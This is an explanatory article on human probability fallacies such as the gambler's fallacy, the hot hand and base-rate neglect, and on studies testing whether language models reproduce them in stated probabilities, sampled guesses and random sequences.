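# Do language models that advise on risky choices reproduce human probability fallacies?

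## Human probability fallacies and the correct answers

A probability fallacy is an error in judging chance that many people make, most of them in the same direction, and that a short calculation can usually expose. Psychologists and economists have documented such errors for more than half a century. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce these errors. This matters in practice because people now ask them for advice on bets, savings and health. Checking whether a model has made one of these errors requires knowing the correct answer, which is sometimes less obvious than textbooks suggest.

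Suppose someone asks a chatbot three questions. They have bet on red at roulette and lost six times in a row, and they think red must be due, so they ask whether to keep betting on it. They also ask whether a fund that has risen five years in a row is a good buy. Finally, they have had a positive screening test and ask how likely they are to have the disease.

Each of these has a well-known wrong answer. At the roulette table, it is the gambler's fallacy, which means expecting a reversal after a streak even though the outcomes are independent. With the fund, it is the hot-hand fallacy, which means expecting a streak to continue with more confidence than the evidence warrants. With the clinic's letter, it is base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is before considering evidence about the particular case (in medicine, the prevalence of the disease). Neglecting it means giving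 it less weight than required by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

### Independence and the gambler's fallacy

Two events are independent when learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. In symbols, P(B | A) = P(B), where the bar means "given". Spins of a roulette wheel are independent for all practical purposes. On a European wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so the probability of red is 48.6% on every spin, even after six losses. A losing streak is therefore no reason to keep betting, and each further bet loses the player 2.7% of the stake on average.

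People often behave as if a fair coin that has landed on one side several times in a row is due to land on the other. *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers* (Rabin, 2000) describes an experiment that Gold and Hester ran in 1987 with 120 Pittsburgh undergraduates. An experimenter tossed a coin with one red and one black side, out of the students' sight, and reported a sequence fixed in advance that ended in four reds. Before the next toss, the students could take 70 points for certain or gamble on getting 100 points if their colour came up and nothing if it did not. Half of them needed red and half needed black. A fair coin gives both groups the same chance of winning, yet 24 of the 29 students who needed red took the safe points, compared with 8 of the 30 who needed black. The gap was smaller among students who had a 24-minute break before the toss, where 18 of the 32 who needed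 red took the safe points, compared with 13 of the 29 who needed black.

The error also costs bettors money outside the laboratory. In New Jersey's three-digit lottery, winners split a fixed share of the stakes, so a number pays more when fewer people bet on it. Rabin reports Terrell's 1994 finding that winning numbers that had also won in the previous week paid $349 on average, compared with $260 for those that had not won in the previous eight weeks. The one-week group contained only eight draws, but bettors in Maryland's lottery also avoided recent winners, and bets on a number fell by about a third within days of its winning.

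How common the gambler's fallacy appears depends on how one summarises people's answers. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, asked 308 Berkeley students how often a run of heads would continue in computer-simulated tosses of a fair coin, and paid more for accurate answers. For sets of ten tosses, the mean answer fell from 45% after one head to 35% after nine, while the median stayed at the correct 50%. About 44% of the students answered 50% every time, and two thirds of the rest never went above it. In this sample, the mean answer shows the fallacy and the median does not, so anyone who compares a language model with people has to choose which of the two to use.

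### Rabin's urn

In 1971, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "belief in the law of small numbers" for the expectation that even a short sequence will resemble the long-run proportions. Rabin's explanation starts from this belief and models it with an urn. The urn holds ten balls, five marked heads and five marked tails, and each coin toss removes one ball for good. After three heads, two of the seven remaining balls are heads, so the chance of a fourth head seems to be 2/7, or about 29%. Tosses of a fair coin actually correspond to drawing a ball and putting it back, so the chance of heads stays at 50%.

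The error is stronger when the urn is smaller. If half of the N balls are heads, drawing one head lowers the apparent chance of another from 1/2 to (N/2 − 1)/(N − 1), which is 1/3 for four balls, 4/9 for ten and almost exactly 1/2 for a thousand. In Rabin's formal version, the person also believes that the urn is refilled after every second draw. Rabin concedes that this assumption is highly artificial and uses it to keep the algebra manageable. The figure of 2/7 comes from the simpler version, in which the urn is never refilled.

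The simple urn fits some human behaviour surprisingly well. Rapoport and Budescu asked people to make up random sequences of 150 coin tosses or card draws. Rabin calculated from their data that people repeated a symbol 46% of the time after it had appeared once, 38% after twice in a row, and 30% after three or more. The ten-ball urn gives 44%, 38% and 29%. The match is partly luck, but it shows roughly how large the bias is when people invent sequences. The bias was smaller when Benjamin and colleagues asked people for probabilities.

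The belief that makes people expect reversals when they know the odds also makes them too quick to see talent when they have to infer the odds from results. Suppose that a financial analyst may be bad, average or good, with successful years 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 of the time, and that the three types are equally common. After two successful years, the correct probability that the analyst is good is 9/14, about 64%. A person who treats the years as draws without replacement from a four-ball urn puts it at 75%. This person underestimates the chance of two successes in a row for every type, but by the smallest proportion for the good one, estimating 1/2 instead of 9/16 for a good analyst, 1/6 instead of 1/4 for an average one, and zero instead of 1/16 for a bad one. Rabin concludes that people may pay for advice from experts whose expertise is illusory.

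Rabin and Vayanos (2010), in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*, extended the idea to quantities that drift. They showed that someone who expects reversals can exaggerate the size of changes in an underlying state and underestimate how long they last. Noor and Payró (2026) represent the same evidence as a belief in a coin that corrects itself, with a bias that shifts depending on past tosses.

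### What a streak reveals about the process

The correct answer after a streak depends on what one knows about the process behind it. If a coin is certainly fair, five heads in a row leave the next toss at 50%. Now suppose that the coin comes from a bag in which 1% of the coins have two heads. A two-headed coin always produces five heads; a fair one does so once in 32 tries. The probability that this coin has two heads therefore rises from 1% to

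0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/32) ≈ 24%,

and the next toss comes up heads with probability 0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.5, or about 62%. Someone who answers 50% here has made a mistake, and so has someone who answers 40%. A fund is closer to the bag than to the fair coin, since nobody knows in advance whether its manager has skill. Five good years are some evidence of it, and the fallacy consists in making too much of them. It follows that a test question which leaves the process open has no single right answer, whether the respondent is a student or a language model.

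Some philosophers have used this dependence to defend the gambler. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst (2024) argues that people who start out unsure how a process works, and who learn correctly from unbiased data, will rule out "streaky" hypotheses faster than "switchy" ones, so for a while most of them will expect too many reversals without having reasoned badly. Dorst's post on the argument illustrates the mechanism with an urn of 100 marbles. Someone thinks there is a 25% chance that 25 of the marbles are red, a 50% chance that 50 are, and a 25% chance that 75 are. Drawing one red marble shifts these probabilities to 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%. An even split is still the most likely, but the probability that the next draw is red is now 56%, because 75 red marbles are now more likely than 25.

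The Berkeley data count against Dorst's explanation as an account of real gamblers. The instructions described the coin as fair, so the students were given no reason to be unsure about it. Benjamin and colleagues also asked them for the chance of heads on a toss picked at random from a set, given that one, two or five other randomly picked tosses had been heads. Anyone who doubted that the coin was fair should give a higher estimate when more heads are known, even if they also believe that neighbouring tosses tend to alternate. The students lowered their estimates, from 46% to 41% to 37% in sets of ten. With five known heads among a million tosses, the average answer was still around 40%. No consistent theory of the coin produces that pattern, though uncertainty of Dorst's kind may well explain how some people come to expect tosses to alternate in ordinary life.

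### The dispute over the hot hand

The classic study of the hot-hand fallacy is a basketball experiment that Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published in 1985. Twenty-six players from Cornell University's teams each took about 100 shots from a distance at which they were expected to make half. They hit 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily explain. Almost all players, coaches and fans believed in hot streaks, and the researchers called this belief a cognitive illusion. Most of the field agreed for thirty years.

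Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, found a flaw in the comparison that hundreds of readers had missed. Their simplest illustration uses three tosses of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they calculate the share of heads among the tosses that immediately follow a head.

| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
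| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In six of the equally likely sequences, at least one toss follows a head. The share of those tosses that land heads averages 5/12, or about 42%, across the six sequences, even though the coin is fair. In the whole table, eight tosses follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average falls below one half because it gives each sequence the same weight, while three of the four heads that follow a head are in HHH and HHT.

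Gusfield (2018), in *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips*, criticizes the *New York Times* for misreading the result and reporting that heads follow heads only 40.5% of the time in four tosses. That figure averages the proportions from individual sequences. Across all 16 possible sequences, 24 tosses come right after a head, and 12 of them are heads. The correction doesn't help a gambler, because the next toss still has a 50% chance of heads.

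It does matter for basketball, because the 1985 study computed one share per player and averaged across players. A steady 50% shooter who takes 100 shots should appear to do about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. The Cornell players did 3 points better on average, and when Miller and Sanjurjo adjusted each player's figure, the average difference rose to 13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. They concluded that the hot hand is real and that belief in it is not an illusion, but that players may still overestimate it or see it where it is absent.

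Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, read the same shots more cautiously. After correcting for the number of players tested, they found one shooter out of 26 whose record clearly departed from chance. He made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 out of 18. They think the four available shooting experiments are too small to detect hot hands of a plausible size, let alone measure them. Miller and Sanjurjo have since acknowledged part of the problem. In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2024), they note that the reversal had rested largely on one statistic and on too little data to judge individuals, and they test for the hot hand again across four experiments.

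Simonsohn (2020), in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, accepts the correction but still thinks people believe in more streakiness than there is. Fans in the 1985 study expected a 70% free-throw shooter to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, a gap of 8 points. Later, larger studies put the real gap between 0 and 2 points. The averaging problem does not arise here because free throws come in pairs. The Cornell players also bet on their own shots. Whether the previous shot had gone in correlated at 0.40 with their bets but at only 0.05 with the actual results. Miller and Sanjurjo replied that such bets reveal little about the probabilities in a player's mind, and that the fallacy described in the 1985 study was seeing something that does not exist, which is a stronger charge than exaggeration.

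The free-throw evidence seems the harder of the two to explain away, and it supports defining the hot-hand fallacy as overestimating streakiness. But basketball is a poor test of the fallacy, because nobody can say exactly how much streakiness people should expect. Tasks with independent outcomes avoid this problem. In *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design*, Protte, Fahr and Quevedo (2020) had people pilot a simulated surveillance drone on which each extra pass succeeded or failed independently with a fixed probability, and still observed a hot-hand fallacy in how the pilots interpreted their runs of success.

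### Guesses and stated probabilities in people

Most experiments on the gambler's fallacy ask people to name the next outcome. This is an awkward measure for a fair coin, because someone who always guesses tails after a run of heads will be right as often as someone who guesses any other way. *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy* (Xiang, Dorst and Gershman, 2025) tested guesses and probability estimates separately. In five experiments with a total of 750 American online workers, each person saw 18 sequences of coloured balls. Participants showed the fallacy when they had to guess the next ball from independent sequences, but the researchers found no reliable sign of it when participants had to give a probability. They inferred that people reason soundly about the probability and make the error when they turn their belief into a decision.

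Later analyses cast doubt on the second half of that conclusion. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results from the processed data and then examined the simplest form of the fallacy, the effect of the last ball alone. Stated probabilities also favoured a reversal, and did so more strongly as the streak grew. Another reanalysis, *A Gambler's Fallacy for Probability Judgments when Event Sequences Are Truly Random*, reaches the same conclusion and reports that existing theories, including a version of the Rabin–Vayanos model, explain guesses and probabilities together reasonably well. Both papers reanalyse the same data, so they are weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, but the Berkeley study had already found the bias in stated probabilities from a different group of people.

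Van den Berg and colleagues confirm that people answer differently when they choose an outcome than when they rate its probability. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (2023) reports that people expected reversals from a mechanical random device with a fixed 50% rate, and expected them more strongly when choosing than when rating.

### Bayes' rule and the positive test

Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 experiment is the standard demonstration of base-rate neglect. Participants read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. For the same sketch, the odds on "engineer" should have been more than five times as high in the first group, but the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

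Bayes' rule tells how much the pool should count. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)].

P(H) is the base rate, and the result on the left is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. For the clinic's letter, let the disease have a prevalence of 1% among the people who take the test. Let the test have a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it comes back positive for 80% of those who have the disease, and let it also come back positive for 10% of those who do not. Then

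P(disease | positive) = 0.80 × 0.01 / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.107 ≈ 7.5%.

Many people, including physicians, give a much higher probability, often close to 80%. They confuse the probability that someone who tests positive is ill with the 80% probability that someone who is ill tests positive.

The same calculation is easier to follow in natural frequencies, or counts of people in an imagined group. Of 1,000 people who take the test, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, 99 also test positive. So 107 people get the letter, and 8 of them, again about 7.5%, are ill. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people solve such problems much more often in this form, where the counts already include the base rate and they don't have to multiply by it separately.

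The posterior probability depends heavily on the prevalence. In a group where 10% have the disease, perhaps because a doctor referred them with symptoms, the same test result means a 47% chance of having it. A good answer to the person with the letter would therefore start by asking who was tested and why.

Neglecting the base rate and reading too much into a small sample are different mistakes, although both can produce overconfidence. Rabin describes a market experiment in which Colin Camerer told Wharton students that one of two urns had a prior probability of 60%, then had them trade on which urn had produced three balls. The students overrated whichever urn matched the sample's proportions. If they had simply been ignoring the 60%, the error should have been larger when the sample pointed to the less likely urn, but it was not.

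### Getting a probability out of a language model

Before giving these problems to a language model, a researcher must decide which of three measures to treat as the model's probability, because the three can differ.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model's supplier exposes these probabilities, a researcher can enter a run of heads and read off the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. This method is precise and needs only one run, but it measures how likely each word is to come next in a text. A model that has learned how people write out made-up coin tosses might favour "tails" after three heads for that reason alone, yet compute the odds of a real coin correctly when asked.

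Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. It works with any chatbot, but the counts are noisy. With 100 samples, a model that outputs "heads" half the time will typically land within about five points of 50%, and occasionally ten points away. The count also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities before the program draws a token. If a model gives "heads" 60% and "tails" 40% at temperature 1, it will output "heads" about 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, about 55% at temperature 2, and always at temperature 0. A hundred identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore not evidence of certainty about the coin.

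The remaining option is to ask the model how likely an event is. The figure it gives is its stated probability, which is usually what a person seeking advice will see and act on. A model's stated probabilities and sampled guesses correspond roughly to the stated probabilities and predictions of Xiang and colleagues' participants. A model may state a 50% chance of tails and still guess "tails" in 90 of 100 samples, without losing accuracy if the coin is fair.

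Reasoning mode, a setting in which the model works through a problem at length before it answers, changes what all of these measure. The model can write out Bayes' rule and do the arithmetic, so a stated 7.5% may be the result of a calculation. Reasoning mode also makes the next-word probability at the final answer much less informative. Once the model has written "so the next toss is more likely to be tails", the answer "tails" is almost certain to follow, and the only way to learn how often the model would have reasoned its way to "heads" is to rerun the whole chain of reasoning many times.

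## Streaks and random sequences

A person can show the gambler's fallacy by saying that tails is more likely than heads after a run of heads, by guessing tails after such a run, or by switching sides too often when making up a list of coin tosses. The leading language models of 2023 and 2024 already gave the right answer when asked for the probability, but many models alternate too much when asked to make up a sequence, including most of those in a November 2026 experiment. Very few studies have tested how models guess after a streak. The claim that a model "shows the gambler's fallacy" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the task.

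### Stating the probability

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of stated beliefs. Besides forecasting and investment tasks, the researchers gave twelve models sixteen questions that psychologists had used to expose human biases. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included a large flagship model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Six questions concerned preferences, such as how to weigh a gain against a loss, and ten concerned beliefs. Each model answered each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, and the researchers classified every answer as rational, as the error most people make ("human-like"), or as neither.

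In the gambler's-fallacy question, the model had to imagine that it had tossed an unbiased coin 150 times and that the last toss was heads, then give the probability of tails on the next toss. The base-rate question was Kahneman and Tversky's problem about engineers and lawyers.

| Model | Coin question: rational answers | Engineer question: rational answers | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) | Preference questions answered mostly like people (of 6) |
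|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 0% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 5 | 3 |

Claude 3 Opus made the usual human error on the engineer question in only 10% of its answers. The other 90% were wrong in some other way, so its wrong answers are weak evidence that it learned the human bias.

The coin question is about as easy as such a question can be, because the coin is described as unbiased and the streak is one toss long. People barely show the bias at that length, even in the sequences they made up for Rapoport and Budescu. Those sequences were 150 tosses long, and Bini and colleagues seem to have turned that experiment into a question about probability. If so, the human error and the models' answers come from different tasks.

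The preference questions gave a very different result. In one, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In a separate version, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed this pattern in all 100 answers, and Llama 3 70B never did.

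Across the four families, the newer flagship models were about 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer belief questions rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. Large models differed from small ones in the same directions, by 24 points on belief questions and 33 on preference questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more data and computing power help a model reach statistically correct answers, while training on human ratings makes its preferences more like the raters'. They did not test either idea.

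The researchers also tested adding one sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard rule of weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and by 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second increase was only weakly significant. Casting the model as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on belief questions.

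On three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities, the researchers gave longer instructions that added a summary of known human biases and a warning to avoid them. Rational answers fell by 29 points compared with the one-sentence version. The flagship models' answers about the coin were already correct every time, so no instructions could improve them.

Evidence on newer models is thin. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a gambler's-fallacy item among many questionnaires and games. It finds that larger models score as more rational overall, but the overall score doesn't isolate how they handle streaks. *CogBias* (2026) credits Hagendorff and colleagues with finding the gambler's fallacy in GPT models' sequence predictions in 2023, but it gives no model version, streak length or error rate, so the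 finding can't be compared with the coin results. No published experiment seems to have given a 2026 model a long streak and asked for the probability of the next outcome, with and without reasoning mode. Current models work out harder probabilities correctly, so a wrong answer about a coin described as fair would be surprising.

### Guessing the next outcome

A fair coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so either guess is reasonable on a single flip, and a bias shows up only over many guesses. Distinguishing a model that guesses tails 60% of the time from an unbiased one with reasonable reliability takes about 200 guesses.

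Even many guesses after the same streak cannot show whether a model has a fallacy, because it may simply favour one word, so a test must compare its guesses after streaks of heads and streaks of tails. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models from 2023 and 2024 to flip a single fair coin. At temperature 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 returned heads every time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so about 90% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 did so 81% of the time. About 80% of people start a made-up sequence with heads. A model that favours heads would guess heads after five heads, which looks like the hot-hand fallacy, and also after five tails, which looks like the gambler's fallacy.

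When one answer should be more likely than the other, models give it almost every time. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 2% of the time. In all eight models, the share of "1" jumped from near zero to near 100% as the requested probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to the maximum of 2 changed almost nothing.

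The models were told to draw an outcome, but they named the likeliest one instead. That would be the right strategy for predicting a biased coin. Always naming the likelier side of a 45/55 coin is right 55% of the time, while naming each side in proportion to its probability is right only 50.5% of the time.

The models could work out the right probability and still fail to act on it. In one of Yang and Zhang's problems, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well. Earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times, and the model had to assign the new one so that the final totals would reflect the true proportions. All five models tested reasoned that they should choose A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

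Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the same gap in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The model returned A in all 200 calls when asked to draw A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, but gave 70% and 30% when asked in a single call to describe the distribution. Step-by-step reasoning and naming the bias in the prompt both barely helped.

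Changing the temperature cannot repair this because the model's internal scores can be too far apart. Before sampling, a model gives each possible token a score. If the scores of two answers differ by g, sampling at temperature T produces them in the ratio e^(g/T) to 1. On some of the researchers' tasks, g exceeded 14. Turning a gap of 14 into odds of 70 to 30 would require a T of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but OpenAI's interface allows no more than 2.

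No published experiment appears to test the hot-hand fallacy in language models directly, for example by showing a player's record and asking for the chance that the next shot goes in. The nearest evidence is an incidental report in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) that some models playing a simulated slot machine described recent results as hot or cold.

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an older model, a series of coin tosses that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The model first continued with random-looking tosses, then switched abruptly to repeating the pattern once it had gone on long enough. This need not be a fallacy. As with the coin that may have two heads, each further matching toss doubles the odds in favour of the pattern over a fair coin. A test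 for the hot-hand fallacy would have to show that a model favours the pattern more than these odds justify.

### Producing a random sequence

A single made-up sequence of coin tosses can't be wrong, because all sequences of the same length are equally likely. Eight heads in a row have a probability of 1/256, the same as strict alternation starting with heads. Averages over many sequences do have correct values. A fair coin changes sides at half of all steps on average, or 3.5 times in eight tosses. Most of the studies of language models count these changes, which avoids the averaging error that Miller and Sanjurjo found in the basketball study. That error grows with the length of the streak.

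For each of 13 stated probabilities of tails, Bigelow and colleagues collected 200 sequences of 50 coin tosses from each of several OpenAI models. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003 clearly avoided long runs, and its number of tails varied less from one sequence to the next than chance would produce. In GPT-4 this number varied even less. When asked for mostly tails, ChatGPT usually ended up repeating tails without a break, and by some measures its sequences were more varied than chance would produce. Most of these models did little but alternate strictly between heads and tails when the stated probability was exactly 50%, so the researchers used 51% to illustrate the avoidance of long runs.

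A simple rule reproduced much of GPT-3.5's behaviour. It sets the probability of tails on the next toss at 2p − m, where p is the requested share of tails and m is the share in the last five tosses, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For a fair coin with one tail in the last five tosses, the rule gives 80%. After five heads, it gives 100%, as does Rabin's ten-ball urn after five heads are drawn without replacement.

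Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked their six models for 20 coin tosses at a time and compared the results with those of people. Even at higher temperatures, most of the models switched between heads and tails about five times in eight tosses. That is roughly 70% of the possible switches, compared with about 60% for people and 50% for a fair coin. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated strictly. GPT-3.5 was the exception, as its runs varied more in length and occasionally reached five or more. In further tests on smaller models, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 came close to a fair coin, while 97% of the sequences from its predecessor, Llama 3, began with heads, tails, heads, heads.

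Newer models also compensate for their own earlier answers. When Yang and Zhang set the probability of "1" just under one half and asked for two answers in one call, the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". They then asked five models for ten answers at a time, with "1" to appear 15% of the time. Independent draws would give no "1" in 20% of sets and three or more in 18%. Four of the models usually gave exactly one "1", while Qwen 3 gave none in nearly every set.

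A set of answers can match the requested proportions too well. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts it as a strength that some models' samples fit the target distribution more closely than those of a true random sampler. This is useful for filling a quota, but samples that never stray from their expected proportions are not random, and a simulation built on them would understate the risk of an unusual result.

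The most recent study, *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), had six current models choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran only in reasoning mode, while Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning ran with reasoning on and off.

Reasoning made the choices more predictable. When the odds were uneven, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies with reasoning. Qwen3.8's average distance from the requested probabilities rose from 9.1 percentage points without reasoning to 18.4 with it.

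Foster also had the models make ten choices in a row, in reasoning mode, with their earlier choices listed in the prompt. At even odds, five of the six models switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% expected from a fair coin. Nemotron switched 41% of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences and 46 of Qwen3.8's 48 contained each letter exactly five times, while independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences in 48.

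Drawing all ten balls from Rabin's urn without refilling it would also always yield five of each. But those draws would switch sides only 56% of the time, so these models alternate much more than a belief in the law of small numbers requires. It may also be reasonable to read the task as filling a quota, since the prompt gave the probabilities and listed the choices so far. At uneven odds, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 kept to a quota, and the other four went on choosing the same letter almost every time.

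Giving the models a source of random numbers largely fixed the problem. When Foster gave them a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1, the average error across the stated probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about the error expected from exact sampling. Yang and Zhang report that models asked to write code for the draw also got the proportions right.

Predictable choices do no harm when guessing the flips of a fair coin, but an opponent can exploit them. In Foster's version of matching pennies, one player wants to match the other's choice, and the other wants to avoid a match. If the first player's prize for matching on one option rises, that player should still choose it half the time. The opponent's prizes have not changed, so only an even split keeps the opponent from gaining by favouring one side. With the highest prize, each of the six models chose the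 option in at least 95% of its reasoned replies. In the experiment by Goeree and Holt on which Foster based the game, 96% of people chose it.

In every explanation Foster sampled from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the correct mix and then argued for a single choice. The random-number tool brought Haiku 5.5 and Luna close to the correct mix, but Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions after the prize increased. Even with the tool available, an opponent who had studied any of the four other models' past choices could earn about 4% to 14% more than the game should allow.

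### Whether models copy human text

Most of Van Koevering and Kleinberg's models alternated more than people do. *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (2024) likewise found that ChatGPT's random digits repeated less than people's did. Exact copying of the sequences people make up can't fully explain this excess alternation, because it would give human rates.

Language models also seem to have few written coin-toss sequences to copy. Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched a million web and Wikipedia pages for sequences of at least ten tosses written as H and T and found none. They found 13 genuine examples on a statistics forum, 161 tosses in all. The search could have missed tosses written in other ways, such as "heads" and "tails". In six large text collections, an H was followed by another H 62% to 81% of the time, mostly in computer code, so a model that copied this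 text would repeat too often.

The format of the answer affects how often a model alternates more than we would expect if it were copying text. Llama 3 switched from one letter to the other at 65% of steps when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, but at only 38% when it wrote them without spaces. The subject matters too. When asked to assign patients at random to treatment or control, Llama 3.1 alternated 80% of the time, although such sequences in clinical texts alternate only about a third of the time.

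Another test compares models before and after the later stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, much of it written by people, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If the bias came straight from human text, the base model should show it at least as strongly as the finished model.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found the opposite for lists of ten random numbers. The base version of Llama 3.1 most often produced lists with three repetitions, the most common number in truly random lists, while every version with further training most often produced lists with none. If the numbers run from 0 to 10, only about one in 650 random lists of ten has no repetitions.

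*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) likens this aversion to the gambler's fallacy, but the underlying experiment had models produce numbers rather than estimate probabilities. A model may also take "ten random numbers" to mean ten different ones, as many people would.

Jang and colleagues tracked the sampling failure across stages of training by measuring the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the requested distribution. Averaged over five distributions, this share was about 20% for the base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and rose to 34%, 45% and 54% in the versions trained to follow instructions. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish every stage, it rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preferred answers and 44% after reinforcement learning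 on tasks with checkable solutions. Further training on text and code without instructions did not raise the share. A version of Qwen2.5 given trillions of extra tokens of this kind had a share of 17%, slightly lower than its base.

These results suggest that instruction training is most likely the main cause of the collapse onto a single answer, although the base models did not sample well either. The results are weaker evidence about alternation, which Jang and colleagues did not measure. Later training stages could still introduce human ideas about randomness, because people write many of the example answers and rate the outputs, and they may prefer a list that looks random to one with five heads in a row. Measuring the alternation rate at each training stage of OLMo-2 would show when excessive alternation appears.

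## Combining a base rate with new evidence

Most questions people bring to an adviser resemble the screening letter more than a coin toss, because the answer depends on both a base rate and evidence about the case. When the prompt supplies all the numbers and reasoning mode is on, models from 2026 combine the two almost exactly as they should. Without reasoning, they often make large errors, which are not always the ones people make.

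### The steps of an update

Bayes' rule is easier to take apart in odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In the screening example, 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people test positive, so a positive result is 8 times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one. That raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7.5%. To calculate this, a model has to find the base rate, estimate how much more likely the evidence is if the person is ill, multiply the prior odds by that ratio, and report the result. Errors at different steps can produce different wrong answers.

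| Error | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:99 × 8 | 7.5% |
| Wrong base rate | Assumes a prevalence of 5% | 30% |
| Complete base-rate neglect | Treats illness and health as equally likely beforehand | 89% |
| Partial base-rate neglect | Gives the base rate half its weight | 45% |
| Misjudged evidence | Takes the false-positive rate to be 1% | 45% |
| Too small an update | Gives the test result half its weight | 2.8% |
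| Arithmetic slip | Misplaces a decimal point | 75% |
| Wrong report | Gives the chance of being healthy | 92.5% |

"Half the weight" refers to logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio).

Bayes' rule requires the weight on the base rate, a, and the weight on the new evidence, b, to each equal 1. In base-rate neglect a is below 1, and when an update is too small b is below 1. A model with a wrong base rate may give a bad answer even if it weights everything correctly.

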